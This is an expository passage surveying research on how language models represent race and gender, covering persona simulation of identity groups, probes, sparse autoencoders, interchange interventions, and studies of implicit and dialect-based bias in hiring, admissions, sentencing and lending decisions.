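On some scales, including how pleasant and how exciting a word's meaning is, GPT-4 agreed with individual people more than they agreed with one another. A system that always gave the average answer would have the same advantage, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4 is better than people at the task. Such a system's answers would be close to most people's without resembling any particular person's, which is a problem if someone wants it to represent the range of views in a group.

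A model may also leave things out of its answers that it would include if asked about them directly. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. People often respond to such words with feelings, but the models mentioned feelings and inner states much less often and relied more on related words. The best model's pattern of answers correlated with people's at only 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did not reliably do better. But when Chlapanis and colleagues asked models to rate words for qualities such as emotion, the best model fell only about 0.1 short of the human level. A model might therefore answer yes when asked whether being followed around a store is humiliating, yet not mention humiliation in response to an open question about racial profiling.

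No written test can settle whether a model lacks something that words cannot convey. Trott argues in *Language models and the ineffable* that a test for a text-only model must put both the question and the right answer into words. If that is possible, a model could in principle learn the answer from words too. He mentions physical pain as an experience that people struggle to describe, and even a face is hard to convey except by saying whose it resembles. If part of what it is like to live as a Black woman also resists description, a model could pass every written test about Black women's lives and still lack that part.

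### When a model answers as a member of a group

Some companies and researchers now use language models in place of survey respondents, telling the model to answer as a member of a particular group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests how well this works. The team recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability or a combination of race and gender. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Four chat models, including GPT-4, then answered the same questions in the role of each identity. The team ran the models in the summer of 2023, so the results may not hold for current ones.

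Wang and colleagues used six measures to check whether models' answers were closer to those of group members or to outsiders' imitations of them. Across four models, this gave 24 comparisons for each identity on a question about what it is like to belong to the group. Models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of the 24 when playing a white person, 18 when playing a person with impaired vision, and 16 when playing a non-binary person. On two questions where identity was relevant but did not determine the answer, including one about immigration, models playing a woman were closer to outsiders in 26 of 48 comparisons. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one model prefaced its opinion with the remark that it might be unable to see what the border with Mexico looked like or to read statistics.

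Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because text rarely includes its author's race or gender. Writers who do mention a group are often outsiders describing its members. White people, for instance, seldom remark on being white, so much of the text that mentions whiteness may come from others. This would explain why the white persona stood out more than the Black and Asian ones, although one might have expected models to misrepresent minorities most. Authors' names appear next to their writing much more often than their race does, which fits another finding. When Wang and colleagues gave a model a name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of the label "Black man", its answers were often closer to those of group members, though still not the same.

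These results do not show that the models lacked the concepts of race and gender. The human outsiders made similar mistakes, and they certainly had the concepts.

Wang and colleagues also found that models flatten groups, giving answers that vary less than those of real members. They blame the way training rewards likely text, but this explanation is incomplete. Let *p*(*x*) be how often a continuation *x* follows a given passage in the training text, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the model gives it. Training tries to minimise

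loss = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*),

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If 30% of the texts continue in an unusual way, the model does best by giving that continuation a probability of 30%. Prediction alone should therefore preserve whatever variety the text contains. Flattening could still arise because writing about a group is less varied than the group itself, or because later training favours typical answers.

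Later research suggests that the size and even the direction of the distortion depend on the task. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models' answers with those of real respondents to large social surveys. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. The models produced caricatures, in which a person's group largely determines their views. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026), simulated people of similar social and economic status also gave more similar answers than real people did, and the status groups differed more clearly from each other.

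*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), by contrast, found that on tasks where many people had judged the same items, models often gave very similar answers for groups that differ substantially in real life. Wang and colleagues also found that personas made little difference when the task was to judge things like whether a message was offensive. Perhaps models exaggerate group differences on subjects where people often write about those differences, such as politics, and miss them elsewhere.

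A model may also contain better information about groups than its answers show. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found places inside a model where the arrangement of demographic groups matched how their opinions differ. But changing the identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error, and not consistently towards the new group's actual opinions.

### Knowledge and the authority to speak

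Even a perfect imitation would not give a model the authority to speak for a group. Wang and colleagues mention parents and carers who have spoken for autistic people and pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people themselves wanted accommodations and less stigma. The carers' mistake was partly factual, and better information might have corrected it. But autistic people would have had a claim to be heard even if the carers had guessed their wishes correctly, because the decisions affected their lives.

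This authority does not depend on expertise. A historian may know far more about segregation than a Black teenager does, but the teenager may know better what it is like when a shop assistant follows her, and the historian's knowledge doesn't entitle him to speak for her. Her own experience doesn't entitle her to speak for all Black Americans either, because they disagree about a great deal.

Suppose an employer wants to know whether a new dress code is fair to Black staff. A model could usefully point out that a ban on certain hairstyles would affect them more than other staff, because that is public knowledge. But if the employer had the model play twenty Black employees and adopted the rules because most of the simulated employees approved, the real employees could reasonably complain that nobody had asked them, even if they would have approved too.

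## How a representation of race or gender can be identified inside a model

A model's answers don't reliably show how it produced them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of Maha, who is asked to collect her children from school on her way home from work, though she has never driven to the school from there. If she arrives home with the children, she may have used a map, but she could also have tried every street, or turned right at every corner in a town where that happens to lead to the school. If she fails, she may have had a good map but found a road closed. Similarly, a model may reject an applicant named Lakisha with or without using a representation of race, so researchers who look for one in its activations need to decide beforehand what would count as finding it.

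### What would count as finding one

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The two already mentioned are that the pattern carries information about the property and that the system uses that information. The third is that the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding imagines giving GPT-3 the sentence "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and asking who was unwell. In her example, it answers "the patient", but answers "the doctor" when "she" is changed to "he". One might explain this by saying that the model represents the doctor as male, and her conditions are meant to test such explanations.

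Yetman sets similar conditions but disagrees with Harding on two points. Harding ties a representation to a particular task, so a model could represent gender when it works out what a pronoun refers to but not when it translates. Yetman replies that a representation should explain behaviour across a range of tasks, just as a map of Toronto helps its owner get from any part of the city to any other. Yetman also drops the requirement that a representation can be wrong, arguing that its accuracy doesn't determine whether its user succeeds. A map that shows only the highways correctly will serve a driver who stays on them, while someone who holds a perfect map upside down will get lost.

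This second objection is fair as far as it goes. But if nothing could count as a model's getting an applicant's race wrong, it is hard to see why we should say that its internal state is about race, rather than about whatever happens to trigger it. It therefore seems sensible to keep Harding's requirement and add Yetman's. A representation of race would then have to meet five standards:

- The activations carry information about race.
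- The model uses this information.
- Changing it changes the output as a change in the applicant's race would, and leaves other things, such as her grades, as they were.
- It works across different tasks and wordings.
- It can be wrong.

Harding expects the evidence to come in degrees, and she thinks the threshold should depend on what one wants to explain. Even a state that met all five standards might not be a concept. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) bases its tests on Fodor's stricter criteria, one of which is that internal states combine predictably, as "gray" and "car" do in "gray car".

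### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. They run the model on many applications from people whose race they know, record the activations, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. The quantity they are after is the mutual information between race, *Z*, and the activations, *h*:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*).

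*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about an applicant's race before the activations are observed, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With four equally common groups, *H*(*Z*) is 2 bits. If the activations fully determine an applicant's group, no uncertainty remains, so they carry 2 bits of information about race. A probe's expected cross-entropy error cannot be lower than *H*(*Z* | *h*), so the activations must carry at least *H*(*Z*) minus that error. A high error is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because a better probe might find it.

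Carrying information is a weak condition for representation, however. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but people don't use that information to navigate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, warns that a probe may pick up information left over from earlier processing that the rest of the model never accesses. For example, if the activations merely preserve the name "Lakisha", a powerful enough probe can learn which names go with which racial group. Researchers therefore prefer small, linear probes. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where clues that a child can follow should also be easy enough for an adult. Similarly, if a simple probe can extract the information, the rest of the model presumably can too.

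A probe can also learn to detect something correlated with the property instead of the property itself. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that separated true from false statements using the activations of an early LLaMA model. When they tried negated versions of the same statements, the probes' accuracy fell sharply, sometimes to below chance. A probe for race might similarly detect income or region.

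A probe for "Black" does not necessarily show which person the model represents as Black. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that standard probing finds concepts such as "cat", not complete thoughts such as "the cat sat on the mat". If a white applicant mentions volunteering for a Black community group, the activations may well carry information about Black Americans without representing the applicant as Black.

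### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to decide what a probe should look for before they train it. With a sparse autoencoder, they can look for patterns first and name them afterwards. Sparse autoencoders are meant to address the problem that single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes a common hypothesis that models fit in more features than they have units by spreading each feature across many units, which is called superposition.

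The autoencoder is a second network trained to convert the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then reconstruct the original activations from that list. Because it can use only a few entries at a time, each entry tends to represent one recognisable theme. Researchers call these entries features.

Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, used the method to look for gender. They trained a small language model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and George Eliot. Their autoencoders turned the 896 activations at each layer into as many as 4,480 features, with 50 active at a time. They then ran 665 short prompts, such as "The girl" and "His wife", labelled for eleven themes. Across the eight layers, 523 features responded selectively, and 74 of those had male gender as their strongest association. But these 74 averaged only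 0.309 on a scale where 1 would mean that a feature responded more strongly to every prompt about men than to any other prompt. They didn't alter any feature to see whether the model's text would change, so they did not test whether the model uses these associations.

It is also hard to tell which concept a feature represents when two concepts always occur together in the training text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine article "el". If all the doctors in its training text are men and all the men are doctors, a unit that leads to "el" might respond to either doctors or men. If it responds to doctors, the model is choosing a gender because of a profession, which may be a bias. If it responds to men, the model may just be expressing a gender that the text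 has already given. Only examples that separate the two, such as a man who is not a doctor, can show which description is right.

Researchers often test whether a feature affects the output by increasing its activity, a form of steering, but the results can be messy. In *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) developed a method for comparing how closely a model links "doctor" with "male" and with "female". As a check, they steered a model towards the concept of food. Its text turned to food, but only 14.74% of the active features were food-related, up from none. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that steering a model towards language associated with women or with men produced coherent text only within a narrow range of settings.

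A feature can control a model's behaviour when researchers manipulate it without being what normally produces that behaviour. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined a feature that is active when the model lacks information about the subject of a question, such as an obscure film. Pushing the feature far above its usual values makes the model decline to answer, but when Che and Li set it to values it takes on ordinary questions, the model's behaviour barely changed. Similarly, a gender feature that makes a model write about women when researchers increase it tenfold may have little effect on what the model ordinarily writes.

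### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention avoids extreme values by copying part of the activations from one ordinary input to another. Call the input that researchers want to change the target and the one they copy from the source. If *H* stands for the activations at some point in the model, the new activations are

*H*′ = (part of the target outside the subspace) + (part of the source inside it).

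The subspace is the set of directions that supposedly encode race. Suppose there are just two activations, the second of which encodes race, and their values are (3, 1) for the target and (5, −2) for the source. The part of the target outside the race subspace is (3, 0), and the part of the source inside it is (0, −2). Adding them gives (3, −2), which has the source's race value but keeps the target's first number, which might reflect grades.

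In a real model, race is unlikely to line up with a single activation. If it lay along the diagonal, where both numbers are equal, the same target, (3, 1), would split into (2, 2) inside the subspace and (1, −1) outside it. The source's part inside the subspace would be (1.5, 1.5). Swapping that in for (2, 2) would give (2.5, 0.5), which changes both numbers even though researchers replaced only the component along one direction.

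Distributed alignment search finds such directions. Researchers first determine what the model would have answered if the target application had carried the source applicant's name. The search then adjusts the subspace until swapping it produces that answer as often as possible. Interchange accuracy is the share of new test pairs on which the swap gives the right answer.

A successful swap is better evidence than a successful probe, because the model's later layers must respond to the change. But Harding points out that swaps depend on finding inputs that differ in only one respect and assuming that the model represented the source correctly. A failed swap is also hard to interpret. If the model encodes race in two places and either is enough to produce its decision, changing only one may have no effect.

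A search through so many possible subspaces might also find one that changes the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li note that the known example of this illusion arose in the units inside a layer, and that it is thought less likely in the running list of numbers that each layer revises and passes on.

### Race in admissions and hiring decisions

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, applied this search to race. They wrote fictional applications to 20 universities and for 40 jobs. University applications listed a grade average and the number of student clubs and recommendation letters, and job applications listed years of experience, a degree and the number of referrals. Only the applicant's name indicated race. The names came from lists of 100 Asian, Black, Latino and white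 names, with "Lakisha" among the Black names. Two small open models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B, had to answer yes or no to each application.

To measure bias, Nguyen and Tan gave each set of qualifications to all four groups and calculated

score = 100 × average of σ(the four decisions),

where σ is the standard deviation and each decision counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A set of qualifications adds nothing to the score if all four applicants get the same answer. It counts as 43.3 if one applicant's answer differs from the other three, and as 50 if they split evenly. Unlike the gap in the test by Gao, Jiang and Yan, decisions in opposite directions do not cancel out. Gemma's score of 13.54 in admissions therefore means that names changed at least one answer for between 27% and 31% of the profiles. It admitted 62% of white applicants and about 50% of Black ones. LLaMA hired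 83% of Asian applicants and 50% of white ones. These figures do not show how biased the models are in general, because Nguyen and Tan deliberately chose prompts on which the models treated the groups differently.

The first intervention tested was adding the sentence "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion". The table shows its effect and that of the intervention described below the table. Each cell gives the bias score and, in brackets, the share of all applicants that the model accepted.

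| Model and task | Original prompt | Fairness sentence | Race averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 (55%) | 19.60 (30%) | 5.75 (60%) |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 (64%) | 20.34 (44%) | 5.31 (67%) |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.20 (52%) | 0.87 (99%) | 9.58 (53%) |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.79 (69%) | 1.79 (99%) | 37.84 (57%) |

The request made Gemma more biased in both tasks, and LLaMA avoided bias only by accepting almost everyone. Other wordings worked no better. When Nguyen and Tan added that they did not support affirmative action, Gemma rejected every applicant, which gives a perfect bias score of 0. A bias score is therefore of little use without the model's acceptance rate.

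Nguyen and Tan then looked for a race subspace at every layer, both around the name and at the end of the prompt. The results were best at the final token, just before the model answers, where interchange accuracy reached 85% for Gemma in admissions, 84% for Gemma in hiring and 74% for LLaMA. They had balanced the answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. In Gemma, accuracy in admissions was at chance in the earliest layer, about 54% at the fifth and at its peak by the tenth. They take this to mean that the model starts to assemble information about race at around the fifth layer.

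The source applicant usually had different qualifications from the target, so simply copying the source's result would often give the wrong answer. To check whether the swap was doing this, Nguyen and Tan also replaced all the activations at that point. In admissions, swapping only the race subspace did better than this full swap for Gemma at all 20 universities, which suggests that it left much of the information about the target's qualifications in place. The results were less consistent in hiring, where the full swap or even a random one did better for some jobs.

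To reduce bias, they replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. This cut Gemma's score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring, with only a small rise in acceptances. It worked less well for LLaMA. In admissions the score fell by about a third, but the model now favoured white applicants over Asian ones. In hiring the bias got worse, with the share of Asian applicants it hired falling from 83% to 20% and the share of white applicants rising from 50% to 85%. Deleting the subspace, a form of concept erasure, reduced Gemma's score in admissions to 2.60 but made it reject every applicant in hiring.

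The subspace that Nguyen and Tan found for Gemma in admissions did not transfer reliably to other settings. In hiring, averaging reduced the score from 7.28 to 2.67. They count this as a success, but deleting a random subspace of the same size reduced it to 3.95, so the race subspace had only a modest advantage. When they presented the same information as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, averaging cut the share of applicants admitted from 41% to 4%. LLaMA's subspaces did not usefully reduce bias in any new setting.

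### What a subspace of 500 dimensions can contain

Gemma's activations at each layer are a list of 2,048 numbers, and the race subspace took up 500 dimensions, or 24% of the total. In LLaMA, the race subspace took up 1,000 of 3,072 dimensions. Nguyen and Tan chose these sizes because they gave the best results in reducing bias.

This is far more than four categories need. The average activations for four groups are four points, which span at most three dimensions. Sometimes even fewer dimensions are enough. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used the same kind of search to look for grammatical mechanisms in a single dimension. Searches that use many dimensions can also fail. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a search for the carried digit in addition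 settled on subspaces with just over half of all the dimensions, yet swaps on new problems worked only 1.6% and 12.5% of the time. That test was harder, because the model had to produce one exact digit instead of a yes or no. Still, it suggests that Nguyen and Tan's 85% is not just a result of swapping so many numbers at once.

The subspace may be large because the model's representation of race is more than a simple label and includes associations with neighbourhoods, schools, speech and religion, each encoded along its own directions. It may also be large because the search did little to exclude irrelevant directions. Nguyen and Tan found that smaller subspaces generally reduced bias better because they interfered less with everything else, which suggests that the larger ones included much that was unrelated to race.

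A third, more troubling possibility is that the model has a separate pattern for each of the 400 names in the lists. These patterns would all fit in 400 dimensions, 100 fewer than the subspace has. Swapping the subspace would then transfer one applicant's name to another, and averaging over it would remove the differences between names, including any between racial groups. The model could therefore produce the main results without grouping the names by race. The search can't rule this out, because it defines a change of race as a change of name. A change of name can also change more than race. Names carry hints about income and education, and some of the Asian names, which Nguyen and Tan had ChatGPT generate, had two parts while the others had one.

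The study's best evidence that Gemma processes "Lakisha" partly as it processes the word "Black" is probably an experiment in the appendix. It trained a subspace on applications that stated the applicant's race but contained no name, then used it on applications that contained a name but did not state a race. The subspace outperformed the baselines, and averaging over it reduced Gemma's bias score from 12.04 to 4.41, though acceptances rose by 12 percentage points. A store of individual names could not explain this result, because the search for the subspace used no names.

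But in the other direction, the subspace trained on names did no better than a random one at swapping stated races. Gemma also favoured white applicants when applications gave only names, but when they stated race, it admitted 19% of white applicants and 57% of Black ones. If Gemma has a shared representation of race, it evidently doesn't lead to the same decision in both cases.

### Gender in the choice of a pronoun

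Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used a version of the same search to study gender in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. In a typical example, one sentence refers to a technician as "they" and the next refers to a customer as "she". The model then has to choose a pronoun for the technician, who has completed a repair. "They" is correct because the text has already used it for the technician, but "she" is the most recent pronoun and "he" fits the stereotype of a technician. People almost never get this wrong, but in earlier research, adding a single sentence about another person lowered models' accuracy by 34%.

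Trinley and colleagues looked for three mechanisms, one for each of these answers. The first binds the technician to the pronoun that the text used for them, the second repeats the latest pronoun, and the third supplies the stereotypical one. In six open models, they found a subspace for each mechanism, and swapping its contents changed which pronoun the model chose. At the best layer, accuracy ranged from 62% to 100% for binding, 64% to 100% for recency and 60% to 90% for the stereotype. Sentences in which two mechanisms favoured the same pronoun may have raised these figures. On 14,400 examples meant to isolate the stereotype, the stereotype subspace's accuracy ranged from 38% to 95% across models.

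A mixture of the three mechanisms accounted for at least 91% of the choices in every model tested, and 99.5% in the best case. Trinley and colleagues fitted the mixture using swaps of whole activations, so these figures are stronger evidence for their general account than for any particular subspace.

They also tested each subspace on the examples meant for the others. The binding and stereotype subspaces behaved much alike, while the recency subspace behaved differently. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the binding subspace scored 94% on one set of examples, the stereotype subspace 81% and the recency subspace 53%. On another set, the recency subspace scored 90%, the binding subspace 32% and the stereotype subspace 39%. The model therefore seems to use many of the same directions to represent the pronoun the text gives for this technician and the stereotype about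 technicians in general. Deleting the stereotype might also damage the model's ability to keep track of this technician's pronoun, "they".

Pronouns are only a small part of gender. A model could use them perfectly and still be unable to explain why women earn less than men. The study does at least include singular "they", while most research on gender in language models still treats gender as binary, according to *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026). Trinley and colleagues left out newer pronouns such as "xe" because these are too rare in training text.

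### Which standards the evidence meets

The swaps worked much better than chance in the stronger cases, so the models' activations must carry information relevant to race and gender, and later layers must respond to it. Because the swapped values came from ordinary inputs, these results are better evidence that the models use this information than steering with extreme values would be. They are not conclusive, because a swap can combine one applicant's grades with another's race values in a way that might never occur naturally.

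The evidence only partly meets the third standard, that the change should act like a change of category and leave the rest alone. Harding's test would be to train probes for other properties, such as grades and gender, and check that their readings stay the same after the swap. Nguyen and Tan's comparison with the full swap is a rougher check on qualifications, and it does not separate race from the other things a name suggests. The pronoun study has a similar problem, because what the text states overlaps with what the stereotype suggests.

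The candidate representation of race in Gemma fails the test of working across tasks. On Harding's view, Gemma might still represent race for the purpose of judging an application written as a paragraph. Yetman's view implies that this would hardly count as a representation, because a representation should keep working when the task changes slightly. Trinley and colleagues studied only one task, so we don't know whether their subspaces would work on others.

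The two studies differ in whether their texts give the model a fact to get wrong. When a text calls a technician "they" and the model writes "he", the model has made a mistake, and researchers can test whether correcting the relevant activations corrects the pronoun. Nguyen and Tan's applicants have no race beyond what their names suggest, so Gemma would not be making a factual error if it treated a fictional Lakisha as white. A better test would use applications in which the name suggests one race and the text states another, such as a Lakisha who describes herself as white. Researchers could then see whether the activations match the name or the statement, and whether correcting them changes the decision.

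## Whether models apply race and gender consistently

A thinker who has the concept of race should be able to use it in more than one setting. If she rejects a stereotype in conversation, that should make some difference when she sorts job applications. Evans's generality constraint is a similar requirement on single thoughts. Nguyen and Tan's race subspace already did poorly by this standard, since it failed when they rewrote the same application as a list. Many models also behave inconsistently, rejecting stereotypes when asked about them directly but following the same stereotypes in tasks that do not raise the subject.

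### Rejecting a stereotype and acting on it

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) began with GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that showed almost no bias on existing tests. One of these tests describes two unemployed people, one Black and one white, and asks which didn't work hard enough to keep their job. On 98% of the questions that didn't give enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said it could not tell. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

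Bai and colleagues then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys and their reaction times reveal which pairings come most easily to them. The version for models has no reaction times. The model gets a list of words and has to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", next to each. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype of women) + (share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype of men) − 1.

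The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference. In one run, GPT-4 had to label 14 school subjects "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven subjects it labelled "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven labelled "boy" were in science, mathematics or engineering, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When the labels were "black" and "white", GPT-4 labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", which gives the maximum score of 1.

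Across eight aligned models, Bai and colleagues found a bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. All eight models linked boys with science. The scores for race were the highest, but they varied with the labels. The association with unpleasant words was strongest for "black" and "dark", weaker for African and Arab names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names. In many English phrases, such as "black mood" and "dark times", these colour words are negative but don't refer to people. Part of the score for race may therefore have little to do with race, though this can't explain the results for names.

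Writing "Ben" next to "office" also may not conflict with rejecting stereotypes. A person who knows the stereotype and wants to complete the task might do the same. Bai and colleagues do not necessarily want a model to score zero, because such a model might be unable to recognise stereotypes at all.

Their second test involves decisions and is harder to explain away. The model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns them to two roles. When the people were Julia and Ben, a young married couple, GPT-4 tended to have Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben one on management. It was also more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a white candidate for an executive job. When GPT-4 did both tests in succession, a one-point higher association score went with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision.

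GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time. It answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science. The hiring tests of Gao, Jiang and Yan also had models judge each application separately, so a model that passes them could still favour one group when an employer asks it to rank applicants.

When asked to check its own answers for bias, GPT-4 mostly failed to find any. The bias appears only over many decisions, and there is nothing obviously wrong with choosing Julia once to lead the workshop on weddings. A person who saw one answer at a time might miss the bias too, so GPT-4's failure may not mean that it can recognise a stereotype in a sentence but not in a decision.

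### Dialect as a cue to race

In the tests by Bai and colleagues, the prompt usually named the group or gave a telling name. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, left out both. They used African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. One of their texts begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart in standard American English begins "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured

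*P*(adjective | prompt containing the text),

the probability that the model continues with a given adjective, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". When the two texts have the same meaning, any difference between the probabilities must come from the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, the latest being GPT-4. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", but the adjectives they associated most strongly with African American English were all negative. In hypothetical decisions across models, speakers of the dialect got less prestigious jobs. When the only evidence in a trial was a single statement by the defendant, the models preferred conviction in 68.7% of cases if the statement was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they preferred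 the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively.

Training on human feedback seems to have widened the gap. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which lacked this training, with GPT-3.5, which had it. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the average adjective for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The average for speakers of the dialect hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger models were also less prejudiced when a prompt mentioned African Americans and more prejudiced when it only contained the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism because they know about it, but do not train models to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

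They also report that the models' views of dialect speakers were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had measured in people, going back to a 1933 survey. The two results are not quite comparable, because the surveys asked people about a group by name, while the models were responding to a way of speaking. People also judge dialect speakers harshly. In an earlier experiment, listeners thought a Black speaker giving an alibi was more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English.

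It is unclear whether these results involve the concept of race. A model might infer that the writer is Black and then apply stereotypes about Black people. It might also have learned to link the dialect directly with words like "lazy", for example from text that parodies it, without representing the writer's race. Some of the evidence favours the first explanation. The models linked the dialect with jobs in music and entertainment, which fits a stereotype about Black Americans better than it fits a general bias against nonstandard grammar. In tests with Appalachian English and with random errors, such a bias did not account for the pattern either. But only a test of the model's activations as it reads text in the dialect could show whether it represents the writer as Black.

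In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the versions in African American English more negatively. The gap grew when the models were shown both versions together, much as GPT-4 was more biased when it had to choose between two people. It grew again when the prompt stated which dialect each tweet was in. Hofmann and colleagues' results might have suggested the opposite, since their models showed less bias when the prompt named the group.

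The two studies can both be right, because they asked models about different things. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and asked for ratings of the text, not its author. Alignment may have taught models to be careful when a prompt mentions a race, but not that a remark about this dialect can also be a remark about race. A person who understood that connection would probably be careful in both cases.

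*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six open models continue text, using 17,479 tweets and their translations into standard English. All six gave standard continuations a higher probability on average, even after text in African American English. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". When the models had to choose between two continuations, Google's Gemma-3 was an exception, matching the dialect 63.4% of the time, but only 42.9% of the time on a separate set of tweets.

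The study also had the models label each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. To exclude translation errors, it translated the standard version back into African American English and kept only tweets for which the model gave the original and the back-translation the same label. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these tweets got a different label in standard English. But the two least consistent models also often changed their label between the two African American English versions of a tweet, so they may simply be unreliable at the task.

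Models could prefer standard English simply because most of their training text is written in it, so the preference does not require any view about race. The results suggest instead that models may misread what Black writers mean, even when stereotypes play no part. The models did have some of the information they needed to do better. Steering them along a direction that separated the two dialects made them match the writer's dialect 18 to 24 percentage points more often.

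### Equal decisions and unequal activations

A model's decisions can also be consistent while its activations differ by race. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma-3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It gave different answers in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name, so the small gap is not the result of many opposite decisions cancelling out.

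Tripathy and Buckmann then subtracted the activations for the white name from those for the Black name in each pair and averaged the results at every layer. The length of this average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. But the difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it seems to have grown roughly in proportion to the activations themselves.

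To find out whether the difference could affect decisions, they steered the model by computing

new activations = old activations + strength × average difference,

with strengths of up to 40. They started with 32 applications with white names that the model had approved. Pushing these towards the Black average in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of the approvals into denials at the highest strength. Pushing denied applications with Black names towards the white average produced far fewer approvals. In Qwen2.5, another open model, the asymmetry ran the other way, and steering was most effective on applications with Black names. A third model, Llama 3.1, stopped giving coherent answers under steering. In all three models, approvals were about equal and the difference in activations grew through the layers.

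This was very strong steering. If the average difference is about 1% of the size of the activations, 40 times that difference is about 40% of their size, far more than changing a name would produce. Che and Li's results give reason for caution about steering this strong. The test with 32 applications also doesn't show how much of the asymmetry is due to race, since this model may be easier to push from approval to denial than the other way.

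Tripathy and Buckmann ran a check with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average differences were much smaller, and steering with them flipped far fewer approvals. This is some evidence that the model distinguishes the two groups of names and not just individual names. But multiplying a smaller difference by the same strength gives a weaker push, so a better comparison would have used pushes of equal size. The same problem affects their finding that the difference from layer 46 worked even better when added at layer 24, because the layer 46 difference is much larger.

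A search for the source of the difference, using sparse autoencoders at four layers, found no feature that corresponded to a racial category. The model may spread information about race over many features, or the autoencoders may have had too few features to isolate it.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that Gemma-3 has learned to suppress information about race without losing it. That is plausible, but they couldn't test whether alignment was responsible, because the base version of the model approved every application. The difference in activations also doesn't show prejudice by itself, because a fair loan officer who reads the name "Lakisha" may well think that the applicant is probably Black and still decide based on her income and credit score.

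### When a model reasons before answering

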